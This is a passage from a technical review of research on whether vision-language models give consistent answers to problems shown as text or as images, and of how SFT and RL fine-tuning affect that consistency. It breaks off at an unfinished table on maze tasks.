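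Qwen2.5-VL-7B matters most for the question of training because most of the models that Chung and colleagues compare are built on it. Before that additional training, it fails almost a third of the questions that it can solve in some form. On the equation puzzles, its accuracy is similar across forms (48.0% from text, 46.0% from the mixed form and 48.7% from the image), but it gives the same answer in all three forms for only 24.7% of the puzzles.

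Most models do better when a problem is given as text than as an image. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solves 79.4% of arithmetic word problems from text and 50.5% from images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one of the exceptions, correctly answering 72.6% of multiple-choice exam questions from text and 72.9% from images.

### Can misreading explain the difference?

Before testing each question, van Sprang and colleagues asked the model to transcribe the image. They then dropped every question where the model got a letter or digit wrong in the transcription. This hardly changed the scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's consistency rose from 64.3% to 64.6%, and GPT-5-mini's stayed at 90.7%. The researchers had already left out questions that were long or had complicated mathematical notation, so the models made few reading errors.

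This control excludes images that a model cannot read. It is weaker evidence that the model read the text correctly while solving the problem, because the transcription was a separate request. A model that correctly copies "2A + B = 15" when asked to transcribe it may still misread it while solving the equations.

If slips of this kind were the main cause, asking the model to copy the text before solving the problem should help. Van Sprang and colleagues tried this, with mixed results. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about one point on all four sets of questions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the equations but lost 3.5 on the exam questions, where a small DeepSeek model lost 13.1. Misreading probably contributes in some cases, but the losses suggest that the copying step can also interfere with solving the problem.

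Van Sprang and colleagues looked for another explanation inside the open models. They took 1,000 labelled photographs and gave the models three inputs for each: the photograph, an image of the written label and the label as text. For each input, they averaged the model's internal vectors over all tokens. They then measured how often the vector for a photograph or label image was closest to the vector for its own text label. Models that matched more labels correctly were also more consistent on REST. This correlation fits the idea that a model reasons differently about images and text when it represents them differently. But a generally better model might do well on both measures, and they leave open whether bringing the representations closer together would make the answers agree.

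### Resolution, font and colour

For REST+, van Sprang and colleagues made ten images of each of 1,085 exam questions. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured text. GPT-5-mini's consistency on exam questions was 85.8% on REST and 67.6% on REST+. Some of this drop is expected because REST+ uses eleven inputs per question instead of three.

Lowering the resolution made several models clearly less consistent. When it fell from 200 to 50 dots per inch, GPT-5-mini's consistency fell from 83.6% to 71.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76.3% to 53.6%, while InternVL3-14B lost less than five points. These figures include misread questions, and Haiku transcribed only 57.4% of the images correctly at the low resolution, so much of its drop is due to misreading. Van Sprang and colleagues report that higher resolution was still associated with greater consistency after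 they removed the misread questions.

The font hardly mattered, even when it was cursive. For most models, accuracy differed by no more than two points between fonts, and the largest difference was 5.3 points. Colour mattered more. Surprisingly, most models did better with red or yellow text than with black.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, found a much larger effect of style. They turned long documents into pages of small print, which takes up fewer tokens than the original text, and changed the font, size, colours and spacing while keeping the words. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 39.6 with the normal style to 37.8 after mild changes, 34.9 after moderate ones and 29.9 after severe ones. (A later passage gives the total drop as 14.9 points instead of 9.7.) The score for finding a particular fact fell most, from 83.7 to 60.1. The score for reasoning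 stayed at about 10 or 11, but it had little room to fall.

Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the vision encoder's sensitivity to style, rather than to information lost from the image. However, their severe changes shift the font size by up to 5 pixels from a normal size of 12, so some of the text may have been only 7 pixels high, and they report no test of whether the model could still transcribe it. REST+ found that fonts had little effect and resolution had a clear one, so poor legibility is a plausible explanation for at least part of the drop.

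Colour can also change an answer even when every word is easy to read. For *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026), Ide, Yamada and colleagues wrote 100 short sentences that mix praise and criticism, such as one that calls a system excellent and its design terrible. They recoloured either the positive or the negative words and asked four older open models to label each sentence as positive (scored +1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

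The average score of Qwen2-VL-7B rose by up to 0.42 when positive words were green or blue, and fell by up to 0.48 when negative words were red. One sentence can move the total by at most two points, so a rise of 0.42 means that at least 21 of the 100 labels changed. LLaVA-Mistral-7B barely reacted, and its highest and lowest averages differed by only 0.04. Mixed sentences have no obvious right label, so a small change in appearance can change the label a model chooses. Colour may also change the meaning here, since writers use it for emphasis.

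Ide and colleagues found that colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B's labels for longer sentences with praise in one half and criticism in the other. The model's label matched the second half of the sentence every time, so its perfect consistency across colours came from following a crude rule.

### When the picture makes little difference

Some newer results look more stable. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on drawings of numbered dots joined by lines, with questions such as how many different paths lead from one corner to the opposite one. The model has to list all the connections it sees before answering, so Liu can check its reading separately from its counting.

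Gemini 3.8 Flash read small drawings very well, even at its low thinking setting. It transcribed 378 of 384 images without error. When it wrote a program to do the counting, it answered 93% of the questions correctly from the picture and 96% from a text version. Without a program, it made many more mistakes, but larger answers reduced its accuracy by about the same amount in both formats. Each tenfold increase in the right answer divided the odds of success by 2.38 with the picture and 2.41 with the text. Equal accuracies can hide disagreements, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed on the equation puzzles. The exact transcriptions are stronger evidence of consistency, because they show that the model got the same facts from the picture as it would have from the text.

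Liu also drew 88 graphs in four realistic styles: circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and objects on a desk. The model made the same kinds of error as with plain drawings. Its accuracy again fell as the answers grew, and it missed horizontal lines 4.7 times as often as vertical ones. Making the same kinds of error across styles is a weaker form of consistency than giving the same answer to the same graph in every style.

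The stability also disappears when the drawings get bigger. For grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 dots, programs that the model wrote from the text version solved 57 of 60 questions, while programs it wrote from the picture solved 6. With the same model and the same way of drawing, the gap between picture and text grew from 3 percentage points on the small drawings to 85 on the large ones.

This comparison is the best clue to why some results are fragile and others stable, since the studies otherwise differ in their models, tasks and measures. A picture and a text give similar results when the model can extract every fact it needs from the picture. The more facts it has to extract without error, the more the results differ between the two. Liang and colleagues' pages of small print and Pan and colleagues' puzzles both require a lot of exact reading. The colour effect on mixed sentences needs a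 different explanation, because the words there are few and clear and the judgement is finely balanced. REST's results don't fit the exact-reading explanation neatly either, as its models give inconsistent answers across renderings of short texts that they can transcribe perfectly.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's errors in reading grids are mostly stable for a given view and change when the picture is rotated. On 96 large grids, the model missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. On smaller grids, turning the picture by 90 degrees moved the errors to the lines that had become horizontal. As a control, Liu also had the model read the same picture repeatedly. Two readings of the upright large grids had 113 missed lines in common. An upright reading had only seven in common with a reading of a copy turned by 90 degrees, and 23 with a reading of a copy turned by 180 degrees.

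Liu used this inconsistency to correct the model's errors. The procedure compares the connections the model reads from an upright and a rotated picture, then shows the model a close-up of any two dots on which the readings disagree. This gave a perfect transcription for 86 of the 96 grids, compared with 57 when the second reading was also upright. Rotating by 180 degrees, which keeps horizontal lines horizontal, worked as well as rotating by 90 degrees, so the benefit comes from having a different view. In an earlier run on 24 grids, the close-ups settled all 207 disputed pairs correctly. The model could read each of those connections in isolation, but which ones it missed in the full picture depended on the picture's rotation.

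## Released models before and after fine-tuning

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives matching answers to 31.0% of the pairs of diagrams in MathLens. Six teams have trained this model further, and Chung and colleagues ran the same test on each training stage the teams released. The table shows the consistency rates in percent.

| Route | Model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | VL-Rethinker | – | 37.3 |
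| Direct RL | R1-ShareVL | – | 41.3 |
| Multimodal SFT, then RL | R1-Onevision | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Multimodal SFT, then RL | Vision-R1 | 21.1 | 39.4 |
| Textual SFT, then RL | Revisual-R1 | 41.0 | 46.9 |
| Textual SFT, then RL | Open-Vision-Reasoner | 42.9 | 49.9 |

RL raised the rate in all six families, by 4.5 to 18.3 points. SFT on worked solutions to image problems lowered the rate by 7.0 points in R1-Onevision and 9.9 in Vision-R1, while SFT on worked solutions to text-only problems raised it by 10.0 and 11.9. Text-only SFT by itself made the backbone about as consistent as R1-ShareVL, the better of the two direct-RL models.

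RL didn't always make up for the loss. Vision-R1 ended 8.4 points above the backbone, but R1-Onevision regained only 4.5 of the 7.0 points it had lost. On the original diagrams, its accuracy also stayed below the backbone's, at 33.0% against 34.7%. This is an exception to the researchers' statement that fine-tuned models consistently beat their backbones.

### Larger and commercial models

| Comparison | Before | After |
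|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B: base model, then the Thinking version | 39.7 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then VL-Rethinker-72B | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 38.7 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without and with thinking | 55.7 | 57.0 |

Only the 72B pair is a clean comparison of a model before and after RL, and its rise in consistency is the smallest of any RL-trained model. The 72B backbone is also slightly less consistent than the 7B one after textual SFT.

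GLM-4.1V has the largest rise, 23 points, but its training data is undisclosed. Some of the rise may come from ordinary instruction training, because the comparison starts from a base model, whereas the Qwen comparisons start from a version already tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-4o or o3, and nothing indicates that o3 is GPT-4o with one extra training stage. The two Claude figures come from a single model with a setting switched on or off, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of training. All of these commercial models have since been replaced by newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on the redrawn diagrams, 72.7% with thinking, but the researchers didn't run it on the modified ones, so it has no consistency rate.

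### The evidence for overfitting

A model overfits to familiar pictures if it keeps or gains accuracy on pictures like those in its training while losing accuracy on redrawn ones. The next table gives accuracy in percent for the Qwen2.5-VL-7B family. "Redrawn" is accuracy on the plain new drawing of each problem, and "modified" is average accuracy over the six structural changes, such as rotation or extra lines.

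| Checkpoint | Text | Original | Redrawn | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 38.9 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 28.8 |
| VL-Rethinker, RL | 41.1 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| R1-ShareVL, RL | 42.1 | 36.7 | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| R1-Onevision, SFT | 36.7 | 35.4 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| R1-Onevision, RL | 35.9 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 29.0 |
| Vision-R1, SFT | 35.2 | 34.3 | 26.8 | 23.4 |
| Vision-R1, RL | 48.6 | 44.5 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
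| Revisual-R1, SFT | 62.3 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 36.8 |
| Revisual-R1, RL | 63.8 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 40.6 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, SFT | 66.2 | 46.7 | 38.7 | 36.1 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, RL | 70.4 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 40.4 |

After multimodal SFT, accuracy on the original diagrams barely changed. On the redrawn diagrams, it fell from 33.2% to 29.8% in R1-Onevision and 26.8% in Vision-R1. Vision-R1 solved about 59 fewer problems with the redrawn diagrams but only about four fewer with the originals. Both sets have the same questions and answers, so a general loss of skill at geometry should have lowered both scores.

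The text versions strengthen this argument. Accuracy on them fell by 2.2 and 3.7 points, so both checkpoints had become slightly worse at solving the problems even when they didn't have to read a diagram. If they still did as well as before on the original diagrams, something about those diagrams was probably helping them more than it had helped the backbone. A benchmark with only published diagrams would not have shown the decline.

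Chung and colleagues write in their introduction that overfitting "likely" explains the fall in consistency, but in their conclusion they leave out the "likely". It belongs there too, because they don't compare the pictures in the training sets with those in the test. According to *R1-Onevision* (2025), that model's SFT set has about 155,000 examples and covers science, general images, documents, charts and screens as well as mathematics. Textbook geometry is only part of this set, so it isn't obvious that the training would make the model depend on the look of textbook diagrams.

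A gap between original and redrawn diagrams also appears without multimodal SFT. The gap is 1.5 points for the backbone and, after multimodal SFT, 5.6 for R1-Onevision and 7.5 for Vision-R1. But Open-Vision-Reasoner has a gap of 8.0 points after SFT on text alone, which can't have taught it the style of any diagram. GLM-4.1V-Thinking and o3 have gaps of 5.9 and 5.4. The original diagrams may be better laid out than the redrawn ones, which a program produces from random starting positions. If so, a stronger solver could benefit more from the better layout. Multimodal SFT differs in that accuracy on the redrawn diagrams fell below the backbone's while accuracy on the originals held up.

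RL nearly closed this gap in R1-Onevision, partly by lowering accuracy on the original diagrams from 35.4% to 33.0%. In Vision-R1, RL raised accuracy on both kinds of diagram by nine or ten points, and the gap grew slightly, to 8.5 points. Vision-R1 therefore became much more consistent but was still more accurate on the original diagrams.

### Which changes to the diagram hurt most

The next table shows how far each structural change moved accuracy, in points, from the score on the plain redrawn diagram.

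| Change | Backbone | R1-Onevision, SFT | Vision-R1, SFT | Open-Vision-Reasoner, RL | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lines | −7.1 | −7.9 | −7.7 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Second diagram | −6.3 | −4.5 | −6.2 | −7.5 | −5.6 |
| Extra shapes | −5.1 | −3.7 | −5.1 | −5.5 | −11.5 |
| New letters | −3.8 | −2.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −3.6 |
| Mirror image | −2.6 | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Rotation | −1.8 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 |

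Clutter reduces accuracy the most. The extra lines connect existing points, so they can form irrelevant triangles and angles that the model has to ignore. Rotation and mirroring barely affect accuracy. They may still change which problems a model solves, but the researchers don't report consistency separately for each change.

The six changes together lowered the backbone's accuracy by 4.5 points on average. R1-Onevision after SFT lost 3.2 points and Vision-R1 lost 3.4. Both started from lower scores, but even as a share of those scores, their losses were no larger than the backbone's. So multimodal SFT didn't make accuracy more sensitive to rotation, new letters or clutter. Most of the loss already appeared in the plain redrawing, where nothing was added or moved, so the new drawing style is the more likely cause. R1-ShareVL lost the least of the eleven checkpoints, at 1.8 points.

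### How much of the change in consistency is a change in accuracy

Because consistency tends to rise with accuracy, the table below compares the two at each step. Accuracy here is the mean over the redrawn diagram and its six modified versions.

| Training step | Change in accuracy | Change in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker, direct RL | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| R1-ShareVL, direct RL | +4.5 | +10.3 |
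| VL-Rethinker-72B, direct RL | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| R1-Onevision, multimodal SFT | −2.3 | −7.0 |
| R1-Onevision, later RL | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| Vision-R1, multimodal SFT | −5.5 | −9.9 |
| Vision-R1, later RL | +10.4 | +18.3 |
| Revisual-R1, textual SFT | +7.7 | +10.0 |
| Revisual-R1, later RL | +4.2 | +5.9 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, textual SFT | +7.1 | +11.9 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, later RL | +4.4 | +7.0 |

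Accuracy and consistency always move in the same direction. For R1-ShareVL, consistency rose more than twice as much as accuracy, while for the 72B model they rose by nearly the same amount. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 20.0 points in accuracy and 20.3 in consistency.

Mean accuracy and consistency have a correlation of 0.98 across the eleven seven-billion-parameter checkpoints, including the backbone. Each extra point of accuracy is associated with about 1.6 more points of consistency, and a straight line fitted to the eleven checkpoints predicts each one's consistency to within four points. The line predicts 21.1% for Vision-R1 after multimodal SFT, which is the measured rate. R1-Onevision after SFT is 2.4 points below the line, and R1-ShareVL is 3.7 points above it. A checkpoint's training method adds very little to predictions of its consistency once its accuracy on the redrawn diagrams is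 known.

The gains in consistency may still be real. A model that reads diagrams more reliably will become both more accurate and more consistent, but the correlation can't distinguish this from a model that has only become better at geometry. The consistency rates are not independent evidence that RL makes a model treat different drawings as the same problem, because most of what they show is already visible in the accuracy scores.

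Accuracy and consistency are less closely linked across model families. The GLM-4.1V base model and the finished Open-Vision-Reasoner have almost the same mean accuracy, 40.8% and 40.9%, but their consistency rates are 39.7% and 49.9%. GLM-4.1V-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking both have a mean accuracy of 55.9%, but their consistency rates differ by seven percentage points. Something other than accuracy must account for these differences, possibly how often a model repeats the same wrong answer.

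Some of the matching pairs must be repeated wrong answers. R1-ShareVL is right on 33.9% of the redrawn and modified diagrams, so at most 33.9% of the pairs can consist of two right answers, but 41.3% of the pairs match. If the match rate covers only pairs of distinct diagrams, at least 7% of all pairs must agree on a wrong answer. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 2% for the backbone. Both true figures could be higher, so these minimums don't show whether R1-ShareVL has become more prone to repeating its mistakes. Separate counts of right and wrong matching pairs would answer this, but Chung and colleagues report only the total.

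### Sampling, chance and the choice of models

The researchers sampled Vision-R1's answers at a temperature of 0.6 but used greedy decoding for the backbone, so some of Vision-R1's disagreements may be sampling noise. They sampled each token from only the most probable tokens that together make up 65% of the probability, which reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it.

They don't say whether this applied to both Vision-R1 checkpoints. If they sampled only the SFT checkpoint, sampling would exaggerate both the fall to 21.1% and the recovery to 39.4%. If they sampled both, it would affect the fall but have little effect on the size of the recovery. Sampling is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because accuracy on the redrawn diagrams dropped too.

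Claude Sonnet 4's small gain in consistency is uncertain for a similar reason. Its mean accuracy rose by 3.4 points but its consistency by only 1.3. The researchers ran it at a temperature of 1.0 with thinking on, so random variation between answers could have hidden some of the improvement.

The consistency rates have no confidence intervals, and the margin of error on each can be as large as about three points. The drops after multimodal SFT are too large to come from the choice of problems. The 2.5-point difference between the finished R1-Onevision and the backbone could come from that choice, and the 72B model's 3.9-point gain is borderline. The changes in accuracy on original and redrawn diagrams are more reliable, since the researchers plotted only the significant ones.

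Each route also has only two models, a weakness that testing more problems wouldn't fix. For direct RL, the selection also favoured successful models. Chung and colleagues had accuracy scores for two more direct-RL models, MM-Eureka and ThinkLite-VL, but left them out of the main analysis to keep the groups balanced and to focus on models that did well on other benchmarks. MM-Eureka solved 31.3% of the redrawn diagrams and ThinkLite-VL 32.9%, both below the backbone's 33.2%. There are no consistency rates for these two models, but consistency follows accuracy closely in this family, so they might well have shown no gain. That would weaken the general claim that RL raises consistency.

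### Reading single facts from the diagram

The table shows accuracy on the two-choice perception probes for four kinds of fact. Guessing gives 50%.

| Checkpoint | Length label | Angle label | Perpendicular lines | Points on one circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 86.6 | 68.1 | 78.2 | 65.6 |
| VL-Rethinker, RL | 86.9 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| R1-ShareVL, RL | 86.4 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 88.9 |
| R1-Onevision, SFT | 76.7 | 63.5 | 67.4 | 60.0 |
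| R1-Onevision, RL | 79.1 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| Vision-R1, SFT | 78.6 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 60.0 |
| Vision-R1, RL | 88.9 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 77.8 |
| Revisual-R1, SFT | 81.7 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 67.8 |
| Revisual-R1, RL | 88.1 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 77.2 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, SFT | 83.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 69.4 |
| Open-Vision-Reasoner, RL | 83.0 | 89.0 | 85.9 | 80.6 |

Multimodal SFT made both models eight to ten points worse at reading length labels, such as the 24 in the triangle problem. This fits their lower accuracy on redrawn diagrams. Vision-R1, however, got better at reading angle labels at the same stage.

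Direct RL mainly helped models recognise which points lie on the same circle. It rewards only the final answer, but a model that misreads the diagram will rarely get that answer right, so the reward indirectly favours accurate reading. Scores for reading length labels hardly changed, rising by 0.3 points for VL-Rethinker and falling by 0.2 for R1-ShareVL. Neither model's training method would be likely to stop a model from taking 24 to be the length of AC in the triangle problem.

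Textual SFT brought the largest gains in reading angle labels, 14.2 and 17.9 points. The scores show most of the gain before RL begins, although the researchers write that this skill improves only when textual SFT and RL are combined. Some other kinds of probe are too rare for their scores to be interpreted. The scores for recognising equal angles are all multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests that there are only 26 such probes, so a single answer would move the score by almost four points.

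The researchers also use the probes to sort failures. They count an error as one of perception if the model fails a probe but solves the problem from text, and as one of reasoning if it passes the probes but fails on the text. If the model passes the probes and solves the text version but still gets the diagram version wrong, they call the error multimodal-specific. RL mostly reduced failures on problems where a model had made both perception and reasoning errors, and a growing share of the remaining errors were multimodal-specific.

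A model can read facts correctly and still answer inconsistently. For every kind of fact, o3 answers at least 92.8% of the probes correctly, yet its answers match on only 59.0% of pairs. This may be because a probe tells the model what to look for, whereas the model has to find the relevant facts itself when it solves the whole problem. The multimodal-specific category is somewhat inflated, because a model that misreads a fact can still guess correctly between two choices and appear to know it.

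There is much less evidence outside geometry. On the supplementary set of 107 problems, the gains from training were again mostly in perception but less stable, and textual SFT clearly reduced pure reasoning errors. Those problems have no redrawn versions, so they can't confirm the consistency results.

### Why text-only examples helped

Textual SFT trains only the language model, and its direct effect was to improve problem solving. Accuracy on problems given as text rose from 38.9% to 62.3% in Revisual-R1 and 66.2% in Open-Vision-Reasoner. A model that is better at solving problems will also turn more of its correct readings of diagrams into correct answers.

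That doesn't explain the better scores on the probes, which need little geometry. Chung and colleagues suggest that the models learn from the long worked solutions to recheck their first reading of a diagram and sometimes correct it. To test this, they counted the phrases "Wait," and "But wait," in the answers of the two models with textual SFT, ignoring any that came within 30 characters of the previous one. Answers to questions that a model got right only after training contained more of these phrases than answers to questions it got right both before and after.

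In one example, a diagram shows a 25-degree angle at point V, and the probe tests whether a model assigns the label to angle YVW or angle ZVY. The backbone chose ZVY. Revisual-R1 after textual SFT first placed the label between the lines to Y and W. It rechecked this several times, checked whether a line from V to Z could form a second angle, found no sign of one, and chose YVW. Its first reading was already right, so reflection only confirmed the answer. In another example, the model started with the backbone's mistake and then corrected it.

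The count is suggestive but can't show that reflection caused the gains. Questions that the backbone failed are probably harder, and a model may write "Wait" more often on hard questions whether or not it helps. The comparison includes only correct answers, so it doesn't show how often the phrase appears in answers that were still wrong after training. A stronger test would stop the model from reflecting and measure how much accuracy it loses.

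The training examples also differ in difficulty. The solutions in Vision-R1's dataset average about 820 tokens, and the pass rate, roughly how often a model solves the problems, is 96%. In DeepMath, a text-only set of math problems, the solutions average about 8,200 tokens and the pass rate is 75%. Short solutions to easy problems give a model little chance to learn to check its work. DeepMath is only an illustration, since the researchers don't present it as the training data of Revisual-R1 or Open-Vision-Reasoner.

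Good worked solutions to image problems are hard to get because, as Chung and colleagues point out, no comparably strong vision-language model has openly available reasoning traces. According to *VLM-R1* (2025), the teams behind R1-Onevision and Vision-R1 worked around this by converting images to text and having a language model write the reasoning from that text, without seeing the images. If the text left out a mark or put a label on the wrong side, SFT would have trained the vision-language model to state things that the image didn't support. That could contribute to the poorer reading of labels, although nobody has tested this on these two datasets.

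Although these models are more consistent than the backbone from one diagram to another, textual SFT made them less consistent between text and diagrams. The backbone solved 5.7 percentage points more problems from text than from the redrawn diagram. After textual SFT, the gap was 23.1 points for Revisual-R1 and 27.5 for Open-Vision-Reasoner. Open-Vision-Reasoner therefore succeeded from text but failed from the diagram on more than a quarter of the problems. RL narrowed the gaps only to 18.0 and 26.7 points, respectively.

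### What "SFT lowers consistency" can mean

The claim rests on two checkpoints that their developers treated as intermediate stages. R1-Onevision's developers used SFT to stabilise the model's reasoning and standardise its output format before RL. *Vision-R1* (2025) reports that RL alone struggled to produce long, human-like reasoning, so the model's developers began with worked solutions. The resulting checkpoint had what they call an overthinking problem, and they designed the RL stage to address it. A low score at an intermediate stage is a poor guide to what SFT could achieve if it were used to build a finished model.

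The results are compatible with the claim that SFT on these two sets of worked image problems made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less accurate, and with that less consistent, on newly drawn geometry diagrams. They don't support attributing the decline to the SFT loss itself, because textual SFT uses the same loss and raised consistency in both families that used it. The decline also can't be attributed entirely to the presence of images, because the image examples were probably also easier and had shorter solutions.

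The gains from RL are just as hard to attribute to the method, since each team chose its own problems. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that training strategy alone can't explain the differences. Separating the effect of the method from that of the data would require retraining one backbone with each method on matched data, which they say they lacked the computing power to do.

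## Controlled training runs with changed appearance

Controlled training runs separate the effect of the training method from that of the data better than comparisons of released models do. Researchers train one copy of a model with SFT and another with RL on the same task, then test both after changing how the task looks. The best-known example is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, released in January 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

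### Two tasks and one starting model

In the first task, a card game called GeneralPoints, the model is given a picture of four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. An ace counts as 1, and the jack, queen and king each count as 10. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, one solution is (3 × 10 − 6) × 1 = 24. The model must also list the cards, so the researchers can check its card recognition separately from its arithmetic.

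The second task, V-IRL, is navigation using real street photographs. The model gets written directions, for example, to turn right and walk to the intersection where a certain hotel is behind it on the right. At each point it sees four views (front, right, back and left) and chooses whether to turn, move forward or stop. A route counts as a success only if every action is correct.

Both experiments use Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta. Chu and colleagues first gave it some SFT so that it would answer in the required format. In a text-only version of the card game, RL without this step never improved the model, because it wrote long, rambling replies from which no program could extract a formula. They then trained one copy of the SFT checkpoint with more SFT and another with RL, and compared the two.

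Their RL method is PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method related to GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and an answer's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds that prediction rather than a group average. A program called the verifier checks each formula. If the formula is wrong, the verifier adds a message to the prompt and the model tries again, up to five times. The model earns 5 points for a correct formula. It loses 1 point for a valid formula with the wrong result, 2 for a formula with numbers that aren't on the cards, and 3 for any other invalid formula. It loses a further 1.5 points for misreading the cards.

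Chu and colleagues compare the two copies at equal computing cost, which they estimate as

$$X_{\text{SFT}}=6N(D_{\text{init}}+D_{\text{SFT}}),\qquad X_{\text{RL}}=6N(D_{\text{init}}+D_{\text{RL}})+2N\lambda D_{\text{RL}}.$$

Here N is the number of parameters, D_init is the number of tokens in the shared first stage, and D_SFT and D_RL are the numbers of tokens in the later SFT and RL training. The last term is the compute used to generate answers during RL. In the card game λ is about 6, so each RL training token takes 18N operations and each SFT token takes 6N. With the same compute, the SFT copy therefore trains on three times as many tokens, which makes the comparison fair in compute but gives the SFT copy more opportunity to overfit.

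### Red cards and new cities

For the card game, the researchers trained both copies on spades and clubs and tested them on hearts and diamonds. For navigation, they trained them on routes in New York and tested them on a benchmark of 18 routes in nine cities. The table gives the percentage of hands or routes solved.

| Test | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
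| Routes in nine cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

With only 18 routes, the second row corresponds to 3 successes originally, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL. The decline after SFT is a single route and could easily be chance, but the gain after RL is unlikely to be. Even if RL had lost all three of the original successes and gained 14 others, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.01.

Because every action must be correct, the gain looks larger than the change in the model's behaviour. On routes with ten independent steps, a model that gets each step right 83.6% of the time would finish 16.7% of routes, and one that gets each step right 97.5% of the time would finish 77.8%. A gain of about 14 points per step could therefore produce the 61-point gain in the table.

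The paper's other main test changes the rules instead of the appearance. The jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13, so the hand above needs a new solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. Under the new rule, RL raised success on image cards from 11.2% to 14.2%, and SFT lowered it to 5.6%. These results are evidence about whether a model learned arithmetic or memorized solutions. They don't directly show whether it treats two pictures of the same problem alike, because the new rule changes the problem.

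### How well the models read the cards

Chu and colleagues also measured how often each model recognized the cards. Recognition and success both rose as RL continued and fell as SFT continued. They present these measurements only in a plot, which includes both familiar and changed cards.

"SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" concludes that RL with an outcome-based reward improves a model's vision. But the reward also included a 1.5-point penalty for misreading the cards, so RL trained card reading directly in this experiment. The results of the direct-RL models on MathLens are clearer evidence that perception can improve as a side effect.

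SFT also trained card recognition directly, since every example answer lists the cards. It still made recognition worse. Chu and colleagues suspect this is because the reasoning tokens far outnumber the tokens that name the cards.

The 13.7% on red cards may reflect an SFT run that was failing at the task in general, with colour playing only a small part. A model that had overfitted to black suits should still do well on them, but SFT also declined on the black suits it was trained on and never matched RL there. Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT runs with different learning rates, some with the vision encoder frozen, and none showed a rising trend that took it above 30%. For RL, they tried two learning rates and had little trouble finding one that worked.

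The small number of possible hands supports this interpretation. There are only 1,820 combinations of four card values, and not all of them can make 24. Many of the red hands probably had the same values as black hands from training. A model that had memorized solutions could have reused them on the red hands if it read the cards correctly.

The test format may also have favoured RL. In the main experiments, each SFT example contains one prompt and one correct answer, but the test gives a model several attempts with feedback, which the RL copy had practised using. In the text-only game, the researchers also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and verifier messages, and performance under the changed rule still fell. They didn't report the same check for red cards.

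### Accuracy on new pictures is not agreement

Chu and colleagues define visual generalization as consistent performance when the visual input changes, and they measure it as accuracy on the changed inputs. They never check whether a model gives the same answer to a hand of cards in black and the same hand in red, so the accuracy figures can hide disagreements.

The card game could support such a test with little extra work. A program would draw each hand once in black and once in red and record whether the model solved both versions. Comparing the two answers would work badly, as with map colouring, because many hands have several solutions.

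The routes don't allow such a test, because streets in Milan and New York have different landmarks and directions and so aren't two renderings of the same problem. The navigation result is good evidence that RL taught the model something it could use elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model would choose the same action at the same intersection if the photograph had been taken at dusk.

### An SFT checkpoint that RL could not rescue

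In R1-Onevision, RL restored only part of the consistency lost during SFT. Chu and colleagues continued SFT on the navigation task until the model was correct on fewer than 1% of steps under a changed rule. Switching to RL then did not restore performance under that rule.

The changed rule in this case replaces compass directions with left and right. In one example, the model had to choose from "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right", and answered "northwest". It had learned the compass words so thoroughly that it ignored the list in the prompt. RL training continued under the original rule, which could reward "northwest", so it did not encourage the model to use the other words.

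This suggests that RL may not repair a badly overfitted model, but the researchers didn't test the over-trained checkpoint on changed pictures. RL might help more if the checkpoint had overfitted to one style of diagram, because reading the familiar diagrams more accurately could still earn a reward, and that improvement could carry over to new ones.

### Mazes with new textures

In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the visual texture of a task. Their model is a video generator, not a vision-language model. Given a picture of a maze and a prompt, it produces a clip in which an object such as a coloured ball travels to the goal. A tracking program extracts the path from the clip, and the path counts as an exact match if every step follows the best route.

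The RL run started from a version of the video model that had already had SFT on maze demonstrations, and used a form of GRPO adapted to video. For each maze, the model generated eight clips, and the reward combined an exact match, the share of the route completed before the first mistake, and whether the walls stayed in place throughout the clip. RL from the original model, without SFT, produced no exact matches.

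The table shows the percentage of exact matches. The figures for the unseen textures come from the paper's appendix. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes, and in Trapfield it has to avoid traps.

| Maze type | SFT, familiar | SFT, new texture 1 | SFT, new texture 2 | RL, familiar | RL, each new texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
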